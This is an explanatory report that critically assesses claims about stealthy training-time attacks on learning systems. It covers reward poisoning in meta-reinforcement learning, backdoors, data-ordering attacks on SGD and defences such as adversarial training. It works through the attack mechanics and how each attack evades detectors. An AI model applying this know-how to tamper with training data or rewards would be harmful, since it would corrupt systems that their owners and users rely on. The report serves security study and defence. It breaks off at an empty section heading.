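# Stealthy attacks on learning systems in use: how real the risk is and which defences need study

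## The claim and the terms it uses

Machine learning systems get their behaviour from data rather than from rules written by engineers. To build a system that recognises pedestrians or ranks search results, engineers feed examples to an algorithm, which adjusts a model until its outputs improve. In this report, a learning system means the trained model together with the data, software and feedback from which it learns. Anyone who can interfere with those inputs can change what the model does later without altering the trained model directly. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such interference and the defences against it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first known attack on a training process to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms.

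Li, Lei and Zhu (2022), in *Sampling Attacks on Meta Reinforcement Learning*, described an attack on meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL). Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. Meta-RL trains a system on many tasks so that it can adapt to a new one from a few trials. The attacker stealthily alters the rewards during training, and the trained system then adapts badly. The paper is mostly mathematics, and the claim at issue comes at the end of the discussion section, in a remark on possible harm to society. Citing a survey of meta-learning, they write that meta-RL already has many real-world applications, and so their "stealthy and lightweight" attack schemes "pose a great threat to these learning systems". They consider their own idea for robust training promising and add that defences still need systematic investigation.

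The passage is only a few lines long, but it needs five premises:

1. A small intervention is enough.
2. It goes unnoticed.
3. Systems in use are exposed to it.
4. The damage matters to people.
5. Existing defences do not suffice.

One of these can be true without the others. An attack might need only a tiny change and still be detected as soon as someone looks at a chart of average reward. It might work every time in a simulator but threaten nobody, because no outsider can reach the training process of any system that people depend on. If existing defences already stopped it, the attack would be real but there would be little reason to call for new research.

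Li and colleagues wrote about meta-RL, a small part of machine learning. Their reasoning extends naturally to other areas, because almost every modern learning algorithm draws samples of some kind, and whoever controls the sampling can influence the result. This broader claim goes beyond theirs and covers far more of the systems that people use.

### How a system learns

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, its parameters (θ for short). A second function, the loss L, measures how wrong the model's outputs are. At each step of training the algorithm draws a small batch of examples, computes the gradient of the loss on that batch (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

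θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ; batch)

Here η is the step size. The algorithm repeats this update many thousands of times. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset at every step would take too much computation, so the algorithm estimates it from the batch. The estimate is good when the batch resembles the data as a whole. An attacker who controls how batches are drawn can make the estimate inaccurate without changing the algorithm's code.

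In RL the examples are the system's own experience. Take a delivery robot that learns its routes by trial and error. After each trip its software logs a reward, positive for a parcel on the right doorstep and negative for delays and collisions. The robot's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions: π(a | s; θ) is the probability of action a (turning left, say) in state s (this corner, this traffic). Li and colleagues work with policy-gradient methods, which estimate how to change the policy by averaging the following sum over many trips:

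Σₕ ∇log π(aₕ | sₕ; θ) · Rₕ

Rₕ is the total reward from step h to the end of the trip. The algorithm moves θ in the direction of this average, so actions followed by high rewards become more likely and actions followed by low rewards become less likely. Only the rewards distinguish a good delivery from a bad one during training. If someone flips the sign of every entry in the reward log, the same arithmetic makes late and damaged parcels more likely. In the meta-RL version, the robot trains on many towns and adapts to a new one after a few trips, so a falsified log would give it a bad starting point in all of them.

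### Where an attacker can stand

Li and colleagues divide the learner into a sampler, which collects experience from a simulator, and an optimizer, which uses that experience to improve the policy. Their attacker acts between the simulator and the sampler, but an attacker could also act at other points. The robot's training also draws on recorded trips and maps from outside (the data source). A program decides which records go into which batch and in what order. A random number generator supplies the randomness for the shuffling, the initial parameters and the robot's exploratory turns. Software libraries compute the gradients. Customers also take part in training, perhaps unknowingly, when they rate their deliveries.

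Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers by what they control: training data, test data, the model's parameters, the source code, or only the right to send queries. They group the random number generator and third-party libraries under source code. The two are better treated separately, because bad random numbers, unlike altered code, can be mistaken for bad luck.

Outsiders reach these places largely because developers give them access. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on attacks through training data, describes three common arrangements. A developer may train a model from scratch on data from outside repositories, download and adapt somebody else's pretrained model, or hand the whole training job to a third party. All three lengthen the supply chain, which is the outside software, models, data and simulators used to build a learning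 system.

### Kinds of attack

A training-time attack changes what the model learns. A test-time attack gives a trained model misleading inputs without changing the model itself, such as a road sign with a sticker that causes the robot to misread it. The altered reward log is a training-time attack, as are all the others discussed at length below. If a system keeps learning after its release, the two periods overlap, and an attacker can poison later versions of the model through the data it receives in use.

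Data poisoning means adding or changing training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Cinà and colleagues distinguish three forms. Indiscriminate poisoning raises the model's error on everything. Targeted poisoning makes it fail on particular cases the attacker picks, such as deliveries to one address. Backdoor poisoning plants a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A delivery robot with a backdoor might work correctly for months but leave its parcel on the pavement whenever it sees a yellow cone by the gate.

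Security researchers also sort attacks by what they violate. An attack on availability makes the system useless to its legitimate users, while an attack on integrity makes it produce the outputs the attacker wants and leaves ordinary operation more or less intact. The attacker whom Li and colleagues describe wants the learner to end up with the worst possible policy, so the attack is on availability. The distinction affects whether anyone notices the attack. Availability poisoning usually shows up as a steep fall in the standard performance metrics, according to Vassilev and colleagues, but a backdoor can leave those metrics unchanged.

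A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Without one, it is impossible to say whether a system is vulnerable.

### What "small" and "lightweight" can mean

Most threat models include an attack budget, which limits what the attacker may change. Li and colleagues describe two kinds in use: volume constraints, which limit how many items the attacker may change, and magnitude constraints, which limit how much any item may change. They adopt a magnitude constraint. Both kinds keep the intervention small, but the resulting attacks look different in the robot's log. Under a volume constraint, the attacker might completely rewrite ten entries out of a million, and an auditor who checks a random handful will almost certainly miss them. Under a magnitude constraint, the attacker might reduce every entry by three per cent. No entry would look odd, but an auditor with an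 independent copy of the log could detect the change by comparing a single entry.

Li and colleagues use "lightweight" for both the computation and the knowledge an attack requires, which are better considered separately. Their attacker needs no simulator runs of its own because it learns from the experience that the learner generates anyway, which they call free-riding. It sees the sampled experience and the current policy, but doesn't need to know how the simulator or the learning algorithm works. They therefore call the attack black-box, while noting, correctly, that the boundary varies by context. Vassilev and colleagues reserve "black-box" for attackers with little or no knowledge who use the system's normal interfaces, and they class an attacker who knows a model's parameters but not its training data as grey-box. By that standard, an attacker who can read the current policy is closer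 to grey-box.

The remaining requirement is access, meaning a position from which the attacker can read the policy and rewrite the rewards. Li and colleagues assume an attacker who has already gained it through a long, covert, multi-stage intrusion into the training system. For the delivery robot, the difficulty of gaining access depends almost entirely on who the attacker is. A customer who leaves false ratings already has it, and a technician at the company that stores the log has it through the job. A stranger has to break in, which may take far more work than choosing which numbers to alter.

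Research papers tend to treat an attacker's knowledge and access as all or nothing. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) points out that in practice both come in degrees. It also proposes that any assessment consider cost, because attackers act only when they expect to gain more than they spend. That seems right, and it means that a figure for computation alone cannot establish how cheap an attack is.

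### Why "stealthy" needs a named detector

Engineers who protect power plants and factories have worried about the word "stealthy" for longer than machine learning researchers have. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) separates several meanings of the word, using a single detector throughout. The detector takes the difference r between each measurement and its predicted value, computes z = rᵀΣ⁻¹r (Σ describes how r varies in normal operation), and raises an alarm when z exceeds a threshold. Noise alone sometimes pushes z above the threshold, so the detector produces false alarms at a known rate even when there is no attack.

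A zero-alarm attack keeps z at or under the threshold throughout, so it is perfectly stealthy against this detector. But the false alarms also stop, and Hashemi and colleagues remark that an operator might notice. Suppose the robot's owner runs such a detector on the reward log, and one honest trip in a hundred sets it off. If trips are independent, a thousand honest trips in a row would produce no alarm only about once in 23,000 times, so anyone counting alarms would detect the attack. Hashemi and colleagues therefore define a second type, the hidden attack, which triggers alarms at exactly the usual rate.

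The same point holds for detectors in general. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) notes that researchers usually define stealthy attacks relative to one type of detector, and that another type may catch them. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (2017) gives the strictest definition, under which an attack is strictly stealthy if no detector can do better than a random guess.

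Staying strictly undetectable limits what an attacker can do. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) works out this limit for RL. The attacker falsifies what a trained agent observes, so this is a test-time attack, but the same reasoning applies to attacks on systems that are still learning. The paper measures detectability by comparing what the agent would see without the attack to what it sees under it. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and the attacker must keep it at or below a bound ε. At ε = 0 the two distributions are identical, so no statistical test on those observations can detect the attack.

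In their smallest example, an agent starts in one of two states, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, and earns an expected reward of 1 if it sees the true state. An attacker who always reports the wrong state cuts the reward to 0, but the agent then sees the rarer state two-thirds of the time, so a simple count reveals the attack. An attacker who always lies in the first state and lies half the time in the second leaves the observed frequencies unchanged and cuts the expected reward to 1/6. The undetectable attack does slightly less harm, and in general, claims about an attack's damage and its stealth have to refer to the same version of the attack.

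Whether a backdoor is stealthy depends on where the defender looks. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) distinguishes between the inputs, the model's internal representations of those inputs, and its parameters. A trigger that is invisible in a photograph can still leave a clear mark in the model. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) reports that defences which inspect parameters easily weakened leading backdoor attacks that their inventors had called stealthy.

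Some RL researchers use "stealth" in a different sense. *SleeperNets* (2024), a study of backdoors in RL agents, calls an attack stealthy if the agent still learns its ordinary task well. An attack designed to ruin performance cannot be stealthy in this sense, even if it is hidden in other ways. Li and colleagues connect stealth with free-riding and with how often the attacker steps in. They rate the version of their attack that changes its manipulation only occasionally as stealthier than the one that changes it at every step, but they name no detector in the main text. The premise that an attack "goes unnoticed" can therefore be tested only after specifying who would be looking for it and which check they would run.

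### Six cases

Six attacks, each entering at a different point, put the premises to the test.

| Where the attacker stands | What the attacker changes | Premises most at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Reward channel | Rewards in meta-RL training | A small intervention is enough; it goes unnoticed |
| Sampler | The order in which clean data arrives | It goes unnoticed |
| Random number generator | The numbers behind sampling and other random steps | It goes unnoticed; existing defences do not suffice |
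| Software | The code that carries out the training | Systems in use are exposed; existing defences do not suffice |
| Data source | Public documents that developers collect | A small intervention is enough; systems in use are exposed |
| Users | Feedback to a system that keeps learning | Systems in use are exposed; the damage matters to people |

The claim in its original, narrow form depends on the reward case, which comes from the 2022 paper. The other cases test the wider claim. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) covers data order, a hard case for any defence that searches for false records, because a harmful order can consist entirely of true records. Attacks through public documents and user feedback require far less access than changing the data order, and the attacker may not need to break in.

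Selecting by entry point shows what an attacker could do from each position, but not how many attackers reach those positions or try to.

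## Altered rewards in meta-reinforcement learning

The narrow claim about meta-RL comes from attacks on one algorithm, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), in two simulated environments. MAML, which Chelsea Finn and colleagues introduced in 2017, searches for initial parameters from which a few updates are enough to do well on any task of a given kind. For the delivery robot, these parameters might give a policy that is mediocre everywhere but becomes good in any town after a few trips there.

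### How MAML uses rewards

In each training cycle, the algorithm draws several tasks (towns, in the robot example), carries out the first three steps below for each task i, and combines the results in the fourth.

1. Inner sampling: it runs the starting policy θ on the task and records the states, actions and rewards.
2. Inner update: from this record it estimates ĝᵢ(θ), the direction in which reward on the task rises fastest, and takes a step that way: θᵢ′ = θ + η ĝᵢ(θ).
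3. Outer sampling: it runs the adapted policy θᵢ′ on the same task and makes a second record.
4. Outer update: it uses the second records from all the tasks to improve the starting point itself: θ ← θ + β Σᵢ ∇Jᵢ(θᵢ′).

Here Jᵢ is the expected total reward on task i, β is a second step size, and the gradient in step 4 is with respect to θ. The signs are positive because the algorithm maximises reward rather than minimising loss. The outer update depends on how well the policy performs after adaptation, so the right starting policy can perform badly before it adapts. After release, only the first two steps happen.

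The calculation uses rewards from both rounds of sampling, so an attacker can interfere in two places. The attacker in the 2022 paper multiplies the rewards by a number, δ. An inner attack does this to the first record, an outer attack to the second, and a combined attack to both.

The gradient estimate is a sum of terms that each contain a reward, so multiplying the rewards by δ also multiplies the estimate by δ. Under the inner attack, the update becomes θᵢ′ = θ + ηδ ĝᵢ(θ). Suppose the policy has one parameter, the step size η is 0.1 and the estimated gradient is 2.

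| δ | Inner step | Effect on the learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | The honest step |
| 0.967 | 0.193 | A slightly shorter step in the right direction |
| −12.96 | −2.59 | A step about 13 times as long, in the wrong direction |

In this simple update, a positive δ has the same effect as changing the step size. Multiplying the rewards by 0.967 is equivalent to setting η to 0.0967, which an engineer might do by accident and never notice. A negative δ instead reverses what the system learns from its experience.

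An inner attack does not alter the second record, so the outer update still receives accurate information about how well the adapted policies perform. But those policies have all taken the altered step. With δ at −12.96, training selects a starting point that does well after a step of −2.59. Once the attack stops, the learner takes a step of 0.2 from that starting point, which was not selected for such a step. An outer attack works more directly, because a negative δ makes the algorithm search for starting points that perform as badly as possible after adaptation. A positive δ only changes the length of the outer step.

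### The game between attacker and learner

Li and colleagues describe the attack as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which one player moves first and the other responds. The attacker commits to a δ, and the learner then trains on the altered rewards and arrives at a starting point θ*(δ). The attacker wants the δ whose θ*(δ) performs worst.

This problem is hard to solve as it stands. To know whether a slightly lower δ would do more harm, the attacker has to know how the end result of training would shift in response, and the obvious way to find out is to run the whole of training again. An attacker who interferes with somebody else's training run gets only the one run. Li and colleagues therefore work with a minimax problem:

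min over δ, max over θ, of L(θ, δ)

The learner now tries to increase the function L, and the attacker tries to decrease it. Each needs only the slope of L at the current values of θ and δ, so neither has to predict where training will end.

For an inner attack with one adaptation step, L is the average over tasks of Jᵢ(θ + ηδ ĝᵢ(θ)), and the chain rule gives the attacker's slope:

∂L/∂δ = η · average of ĝᵢ(θ) · ∇Jᵢ(θᵢ′)

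The first factor is the direction in which the learner moved according to the honest rewards, and the second is the direction that would improve the adapted policy further. When the two directions broadly agree, the slope is positive and the attacker lowers δ. The attacker can free-ride because it can estimate both factors from the learner's own records. It has to read the policy because both factors contain ∇log π, which it cannot compute from a list of rewards.

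The simplification changes the attacker's goal a little. In the minimax problem for the inner attack, the attacker minimises the learner's return while its adaptation rewards are false. The owner of a delivery robot may care more about how it performs after the attack has ended. The two are related, but the δ that most reduces return during the attack need not be the one that most harms later performance.

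Li and colleagues propose two ways to find δ during training. In the Intermittent Attack, the attacker holds δ fixed for several learner updates, then changes it once. In the Persistent Attack, δ changes at every step along with the learner's parameters. Between changes, the Intermittent attacker still multiplies rewards by the current δ, so the learner never receives unaltered rewards.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

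The main theoretical result is that both schemes find an optimal attack within O(ε⁻²) iterations. Li and colleagues define an optimal attack as an ε-first-order stationary point, a point where the relevant slope is no steeper than ε. This ε is unrelated to the detectability bound that Franzmeyer and colleagues write with the same letter. The number of iterations grows at most in proportion to 1/ε², so an attacker who wants to halve the remaining slope may need four times as many iterations.

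This guarantee is useful to the attacker because it rules out a search that never converges or that takes exponentially longer as the tolerance shrinks. The attack could still be slow in practice, since the notation hides a constant that could be large. A stationary point might also be only the worst δ in its neighbourhood, or a flat stretch where small changes make no difference. The theorem doesn't guarantee a minimum amount of damage, and it doesn't cover detection. Results of this type also depend on assumptions about the smoothness of L, which are difficult to check for a policy represented by a neural network. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) studies the separate question of whether a given task can be poisoned at all within a budget, for a mathematically simple class of RL problems.

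### The experiments

Li and colleagues tested the attacks on two standard benchmarks. In 2D navigation, a point on a plane must move to a goal, and in Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot must run at a target speed. The goal position and target speed differ from task to task. Both benchmarks penalise the agent for being away from its target, so returns are negative and a good agent scores close to zero. The results for the inner attack with one adaptation step were as follows.

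| Benchmark | No attack | Intermittent Attack | Persistent Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D navigation | −10.92 | −30.06 | −298.77 |
| Half-Cheetah | −63.41 | −129.25 | −101.13 |

An agent that does nothing provides a baseline for the navigation scores. In the usual settings of this benchmark, an episode lasts up to 100 steps, the penalty at each step is the distance to the goal, and the goals are spread evenly over a unit square centred on the start. An agent that never moved would be 0.38 units from its goal on average and score about −38. If Li and colleagues kept those settings, the agent trained under the Intermittent Attack was only a little better than a motionless one. The agent trained under the Persistent Attack had learned to leave the area, since it was on average about three units from its goal and no goal is much more than 0.7 units from the start.

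On Half-Cheetah, the more demanding benchmark, the attacks did proportionally less harm than in navigation. The penalty roughly doubled under the Intermittent Attack and rose by about 60 per cent under the Persistent Attack, whereas in navigation the Persistent Attack did more harm. The environments might explain this difference, but it might also be chance, because the reported deviations come from ten tests of a single trained policy.

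Ten tests of one policy show how much its score varies between tests, but not how much it would vary if the researchers retrained from a different random seed. In RL, that variation is often large. *Attack MetaRL*, the public code release by Li, Lei and Zhu, gives example commands that train with and without the attacks, all using the same single random seed, and a test command that evaluates one saved policy on ten batches of twenty tasks. Even with one training run per condition, a difference as large as the one between −10.92 and −298.77 is unlikely to be chance. The gap between −101.13 and −129.25 is much weaker evidence that one attack is worse than the other, and even for the comparison with −63.41, repeated runs would be needed to measure the size of the effect reliably.

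*The effects of negative adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2018) found that MAML's adaptation step can significantly lower an agent's performance in meta-RL with no attacker present, even on the tasks used for training. A fall in performance after adaptation is therefore not a clear sign of tampering. An operator who saw one in Half-Cheetah could reasonably blame the algorithm, which helps an attacker. The same ambiguity makes it harder for researchers to attribute a moderate fall to their attack.

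### Was the effort minor?

Li and colleagues conclude that a "minor effort" by the attacker can significantly worsen learning. The values of δ at the end of their experiments range from 0.98 to −39.56. At 0.98, the attacker reduces every penalty by two per cent. In the run that ended at −39.56, whatever magnitude limit applied allowed the attacker to turn a penalty of 1 into a bonus of almost 40.

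The effort is also minor in that the attacker chooses only one number. However, the attack alters every reward in the record, so by volume of data it is as large as an attack on that round of sampling can be. Readers who take "minor effort" to mean "a small change to the data" will be misled by at least some of the results.

If a run ended with δ at 0.98, at the mild end of the range, and the learner still performed badly, the final δ can hardly be the reason, since it only changes the step size from 0.1 to 0.098. More extreme values of δ earlier in training might have caused the poor performance, or the run might have gone badly even without the attack. Recording δ throughout training and comparing the results with several unattacked runs would distinguish these explanations.

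### Would anyone notice?

The experiments include no detector, so they do not measure stealth. We can work out on paper how two simple checks would perform.

The easiest check is on the range of the rewards. In the standard versions of both benchmarks, every unaltered reward is zero or below. A negative δ turns the penalties into bonuses, so a program that flagged any reward above zero would raise an alarm almost as soon as δ became negative. The check takes one line of code and requires no knowledge of the attack. It would miss a negative δ in a task with both bonuses and penalties, such as the delivery robot's. There the owner would have to compare rewards with outcomes to notice that broken parcels were earning high rewards.

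A positive δ passes the range check, so the owner might look at average rewards instead. Suppose the owner knows the honest average return of a fixed policy, and the standard deviation of returns across episodes is half that average. The owner would need about 5,000 episodes to detect a two per cent change nine times out of ten, with a false alarm rate of five per cent. The number would be higher during training, because the honest average changes as the policy changes. An attack at 0.98 could therefore escape this check for a long time.

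These checks would miss attacks that barely change the learner's steps, while attacks that reverse its steps would be obvious on these benchmarks. As in Franzmeyer and colleagues' example, the most damaging version is not the stealthy one. An attack between these extremes may be both harmful and hard to detect, perhaps one with a positive δ large enough to make the learner overshoot. Showing this would require an experiment with a named detector.

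In *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*, Li, Zhang and Wu (2024) handle stealth more carefully, although they don't run a detector either. Their attacker looks for the smallest changes that make the learner adopt a particular policy, measured by the sum of the squared differences between the true and altered rewards. It can also falsify the record of which state the agent reached, but only by substituting a state that the agent could have reached from where it was, so a check for impossible events would not flag the altered states. On the same squared measure, the alteration at δ = −39.56 is about four million times as large as the one at δ = 0.98.

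### What the attacker has to know

The same paper is useful for comparing uses of the term "black-box". Li, Zhang and Wu's attacker doesn't know how the environment behaves or which RL algorithm the learner uses. It works from the recorded transitions and doesn't use the learner's parameters. It mainly needs to know in advance which states can follow which, and the paper argues that an attacker could learn this by watching. The test environment is a maze, so the method may not work on a robot with continuous movements.

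The attacker in the 2022 meta-RL paper has more of the knowledge that matters, because it reads the current policy, but it usually has to break into the system to do so. An attacker with that access could probably do simpler and more damaging things, such as replacing the trained policy. The reward attack would still appeal to an intruder who could reach the stream of rewards but could not write to the model's files.

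Such an intruder may also find few meta-RL systems to attack. Li and colleagues' paper appeals to real-world applications, but the description accompanying their code makes the weaker case that, although meta-RL "has not been extensively applied", waiting until attacks occur would be too late. That is a reasonable argument for doing the research early, but it doesn't support the statement that the attacks already pose a great threat to systems in use.

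### What normalisation does to the attack

Many RL programs compute updates from advantages rather than raw rewards. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than predicted. The programs may then normalise the advantages in each batch so that learning doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. The MAML implementation in garage, an open-source RL library, has a setting that rescales advantages to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Engineers use this to stabilise training, but simple algebra shows that it also affects the attack.

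Let A₁, …, Aₙ be the advantages in a batch, with mean m and standard deviation s. The normalised advantages are

Âₖ = (Aₖ − m) / s

Now multiply every reward by the same δ, and suppose the program's expectations come from the same altered rewards, so that every advantage is multiplied by δ as well. The mean becomes δm. The standard deviation becomes |δ|s, with the absolute value because a standard deviation is never negative. The new normalised advantages are

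(δAₖ − δm) / (|δ|s) = (δ/|δ|) · Âₖ

The factor δ/|δ| is +1 for any positive δ and −1 for any negative one. Normalisation therefore removes a positive δ and reduces a negative δ to a change of sign.

We can check this with two delivery trips whose advantages are 1 and 3. Their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 1, so the normalised values are −1 and +1. With δ = 0.967 the advantages become 0.967 and 2.901, which again normalise to −1 and +1. With δ = −12.96 they become −12.96 and −38.88, which normalise to +1 and −1, so the worse trip now looks like the better one. If the normalised gradient in the earlier example were also 2, the three inner steps would be 0.2, 0.2 and −0.2. The learner would still move in the wrong direction under the negative δ, but its step would no longer be 13 times too long.

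When advantages are normalised, L is the same for every positive δ, so its slope there is zero and δ = 1 is a stationary point. An attacker could therefore meet the theorem's definition of an optimal attack by leaving the rewards unchanged. In any experiment that normalised advantages, a δ that stayed positive throughout training could not have caused harm.

The cancellation is exact only under certain conditions. Programs usually add a tiny constant to s to avoid dividing by zero, but the constant matters only when the advantages are almost equal. The expectations also have to scale with the rewards, which they won't if the program learned them earlier from unaltered data. Most importantly, the attacker has to apply the same δ to the whole batch. If the advantages of three trips are 1, 2 and 3, and the attacker halves only the highest, the second-best trip becomes the best, and rescaling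 the batch won't restore the order.

*Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), a paper on RL controllers for radio networks, already describes an attacker that alters rewards only when the learner's recent rewards are high. It either flips the sign of the reward or multiplies it by a positive factor below 1. Normalisation doesn't cancel even the scaling when altered and honest rewards are in the same batch. This attacker needs more knowledge than the one in the 2022 paper, because it knows both the model of the environment and the learning algorithm. The 2026 paper also deals with ordinary RL, so it doesn't show how well the approach would work against a learner that trains on many tasks.

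### Training against the attacker

One defence, based on the minimax problem, is to train the learner while an adversary adjusts δ against it, so that it may find a starting point that adapts well even when the rewards are false. Li and colleagues tried this with mixed results. In navigation with one adaptation step, robust training brought performance close to the unattacked benchmark, but it failed in harder settings. With two adaptation steps, the benchmark was −6.41 and the robustly trained agent scored −33.67, which in the usual settings is again close to the score of an agent that stands still. In Half-Cheetah, the method failed under the combined attack. It seems promising only in the sense that the idea deserves more work.

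Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the 2022 experiments. The closest follow-up is *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2025), which appeared at a major machine learning conference in 2026. Sasnauskas and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, they are the first to study reward poisoning in meta-RL. The 2022 paper, which they don't cite, did so earlier, although its attack targets a different stage of a system's life.

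Sasnauskas and colleagues study a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, that adapts to a new task without changing its parameters. It infers what to do next from the history of its own actions and rewards. The attacker falsifies rewards after release, while the model is adapting, and leaves the original training alone.

Their defence adds another training stage before release. They create 200 tasks, each with its own attacker, and train the attackers and the model together. The attackers learn which false rewards do the most harm, and the model learns to choose the best action anyway. In the main experiment, the model chooses repeatedly among five options whose average rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the attacker alters the reward on 40 per cent of the steps. The table gives the regret, the total reward lost over 500 steps compared with always choosing the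 best option. Choosing at random would give a regret of about 167.

| Algorithm | No attack | Random alteration | Attacker trained against that algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with adversarial training | 13.0 | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| Same transformer without it | 11.5 | 37.2 | 59.4 |
| Thompson sampling (a standard method) | 8.7 | 34.2 | 94.3 |
| Method that discards extreme rewards | 15.8 | 31.8 | 82.5 |

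These are averages over ten replications, and the differences in the last column are far larger than the reported uncertainty. The attack is also strong enough to reverse the order of any two options. The attacker adds a fixed amount to each option's reward and is penalised if the square root of the sum of the squares of these amounts exceeds 3. It could lower one option by 2 and raise another by 2 while staying under that limit. With 40 per cent of the rewards altered, this would shift the gap between the two options' observed averages by 1.6 over many steps. Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest that the trained model resists because it has learned what real tasks look like and can discount rewards that no real task would produce.

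However, the adversarially trained model does slightly worse than its counterpart without that training when there is no attack, and it does worse than the method that discards extreme rewards when the alterations are random. In a grid world where the agent has to find the more valuable of two goals, adversarial training lowered the average reward without an attack from 306.8 to 267.4. When each version faced an attacker trained against it, adversarial training raised the reward from 143.5 to 242.2. An operator who thinks attacks are unlikely might reasonably decide against adversarial training.

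The protection also depends on training against the right kind of attacker. Sasnauskas and colleagues trained a more capable attacker that watches the learner's history and changes its alterations over time. Against this attacker, the regret of a model trained only on fixed alterations rose from 22.8 to 88.1, about the same as that of methods with no adversarial training. A model trained against the more capable attacker had a regret of 37.1 under the same attack, but its regret without any attack was 21.3, more than twice that of Thompson sampling.

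The defence also needs training tasks whose best action is known. Replacing 30 per cent of those actions with the second-best choice raised regret under attack from 24.2 to 41.2. The best action is easy to look up in a game with five options, but a delivery company would need a simulator whose rewards it could trust, covering many towns where it already knew the best routes.

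## Clean training data supplied in a harmful order

An owner who keeps an honest copy of the reward log can find a false reward by comparing the two. A data-ordering attack leaves nothing of this kind to find, because every example and label is genuine and the attacker chooses only when the learner sees them. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced such attacks against stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of updating a model one batch at a time. They describe three manipulations:

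- Batch reordering keeps each batch intact and changes the sequence of batches.
- Batch reshuffling moves individual examples between batches, but still uses each example once per epoch (one full pass through the data).
- Batch replacement fills batches with whichever genuine examples the attacker wants, so some may appear several times and others never.

Rearranging the examples inside a single batch would achieve nothing, since the update uses their average gradient.

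### Why the order matters

Suppose the learner trains on two batches with losses L₁ and L₂. Let g₁ and g₂ be their gradients at the starting point θ, and let H₁ and H₂ be their second derivatives, which measure how quickly each gradient changes as θ moves. (With many parameters, each H is a matrix called the Hessian.) If batch 1 comes first, the learner moves to θ − ηg₁. At that point the gradient of L₂ is no longer g₂ but approximately g₂ − ηH₂g₁. The two possible orders therefore end at:

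Batch 1 first: θ − η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₂g₁

Batch 2 first: θ − η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₁g₂

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one gives the effect of order:

η²(H₂g₁ − H₁g₂)

In a simple example, batch 1 has loss L₁ = ½(θ − 1)² and batch 2 has loss L₂ = 1.5(θ + 1)². The learning rate η is 0.1, and training starts at θ = 0. Batch 1 pulls θ towards 1, and batch 2 pulls it more strongly towards −1. The gradients at the start are −1 and 3, and the second derivatives are 1 and 3.

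| Order | After one step | Next gradient | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 1, then batch 2 | 0.1 | 3.3 | −0.23 |
| Batch 2, then batch 1 | −0.3 | −1.3 | −0.17 |

The difference is −0.06, and the formula gives 0.01 × (3 × (−1) − 1 × 3) = −0.06. The match is exact because both losses are quadratic.

A gap of 0.06 is harmless, but the gap grows when similar batches are grouped together. The combined loss is lowest at θ = −0.5. If the learner alternates between the two batches ten times, it ends at −0.62 or −0.45, depending on which comes first. If it takes ten steps on one batch and then ten on the other, it ends at −0.95 or 0.31. A delivery robot that trained on all its summer photographs and then on all its winter ones would end up fitted mostly to winter.

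For N batches, the same expansion gives

θ_end ≈ θ − η Σ gⱼ + η² Σ Hⱼgₖ

where the last sum runs over every pair in which batch k comes before batch j. The sum of the gradients is the same in any order, so the attack works through the sum over pairs. The approximation drops terms that grow with N³η³, which may be large over a whole epoch. It explains why order matters, but it can't predict how much damage a given order will do.

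### How the attacker chooses an order

Calculating the sum over pairs directly would take a lot of computation. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, or 1,563 batches of 32. To compute Hⱼgₖ for every pair in both orders, an attacker would need about 2.4 million matrix-vector products. In *Commute Your Domains*, Rukhovich, Podolskiy and Piontkovskaya (2025) derive the same two-order difference for training on several kinds of data and estimate that one such product takes about twice as much computation as a gradient.

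In Shumailov and colleagues' attack, the attacker ranks examples or batches by loss alone as a shortcut, because examples with a large loss usually have large gradients. The attacker then supplies them from low to high loss, from high to low, or in one of two patterns that alternate between parts of the ranking.

A white-box attacker can compute the loss on the model under attack. A black-box attacker has no access to that model, so it trains a surrogate model on the same batches as they pass. During the first epoch, it also records the data and lets it through in the original order. After that, it discards each incoming batch and substitutes one from its own ranking.

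The surrogate can be much weaker than the target because the attacker needs only a rough ranking. In attacks on the image classifier ResNet-18, the surrogate was LeNet-5, a far smaller network, and the black-box attacks did about as much damage as the white-box ones. The attacker must also train the small model and calculate one loss per example per epoch, which is a modest amount of computation for anyone who can already run code where the data passes.

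The theory also suggests that reshuffling should do more harm than reordering. For a model with one parameter and normally distributed gradients, the paper gives a condition under which high-to-low ordering increases the order-dependent term:

σ/μ ≥ √π (M/m − 1)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the gradients, and m and M are bounds on the second derivative. Averaging over 32 randomly chosen examples divides σ by about 5.7 and leaves μ unchanged, so an attacker has much less variation to exploit when reordering whole batches than when reordering individual examples. A larger order-dependent term isn't always harmful, since in the worked case −0.23 is closer to the best value than −0.17.

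### Accuracy lost on images and text

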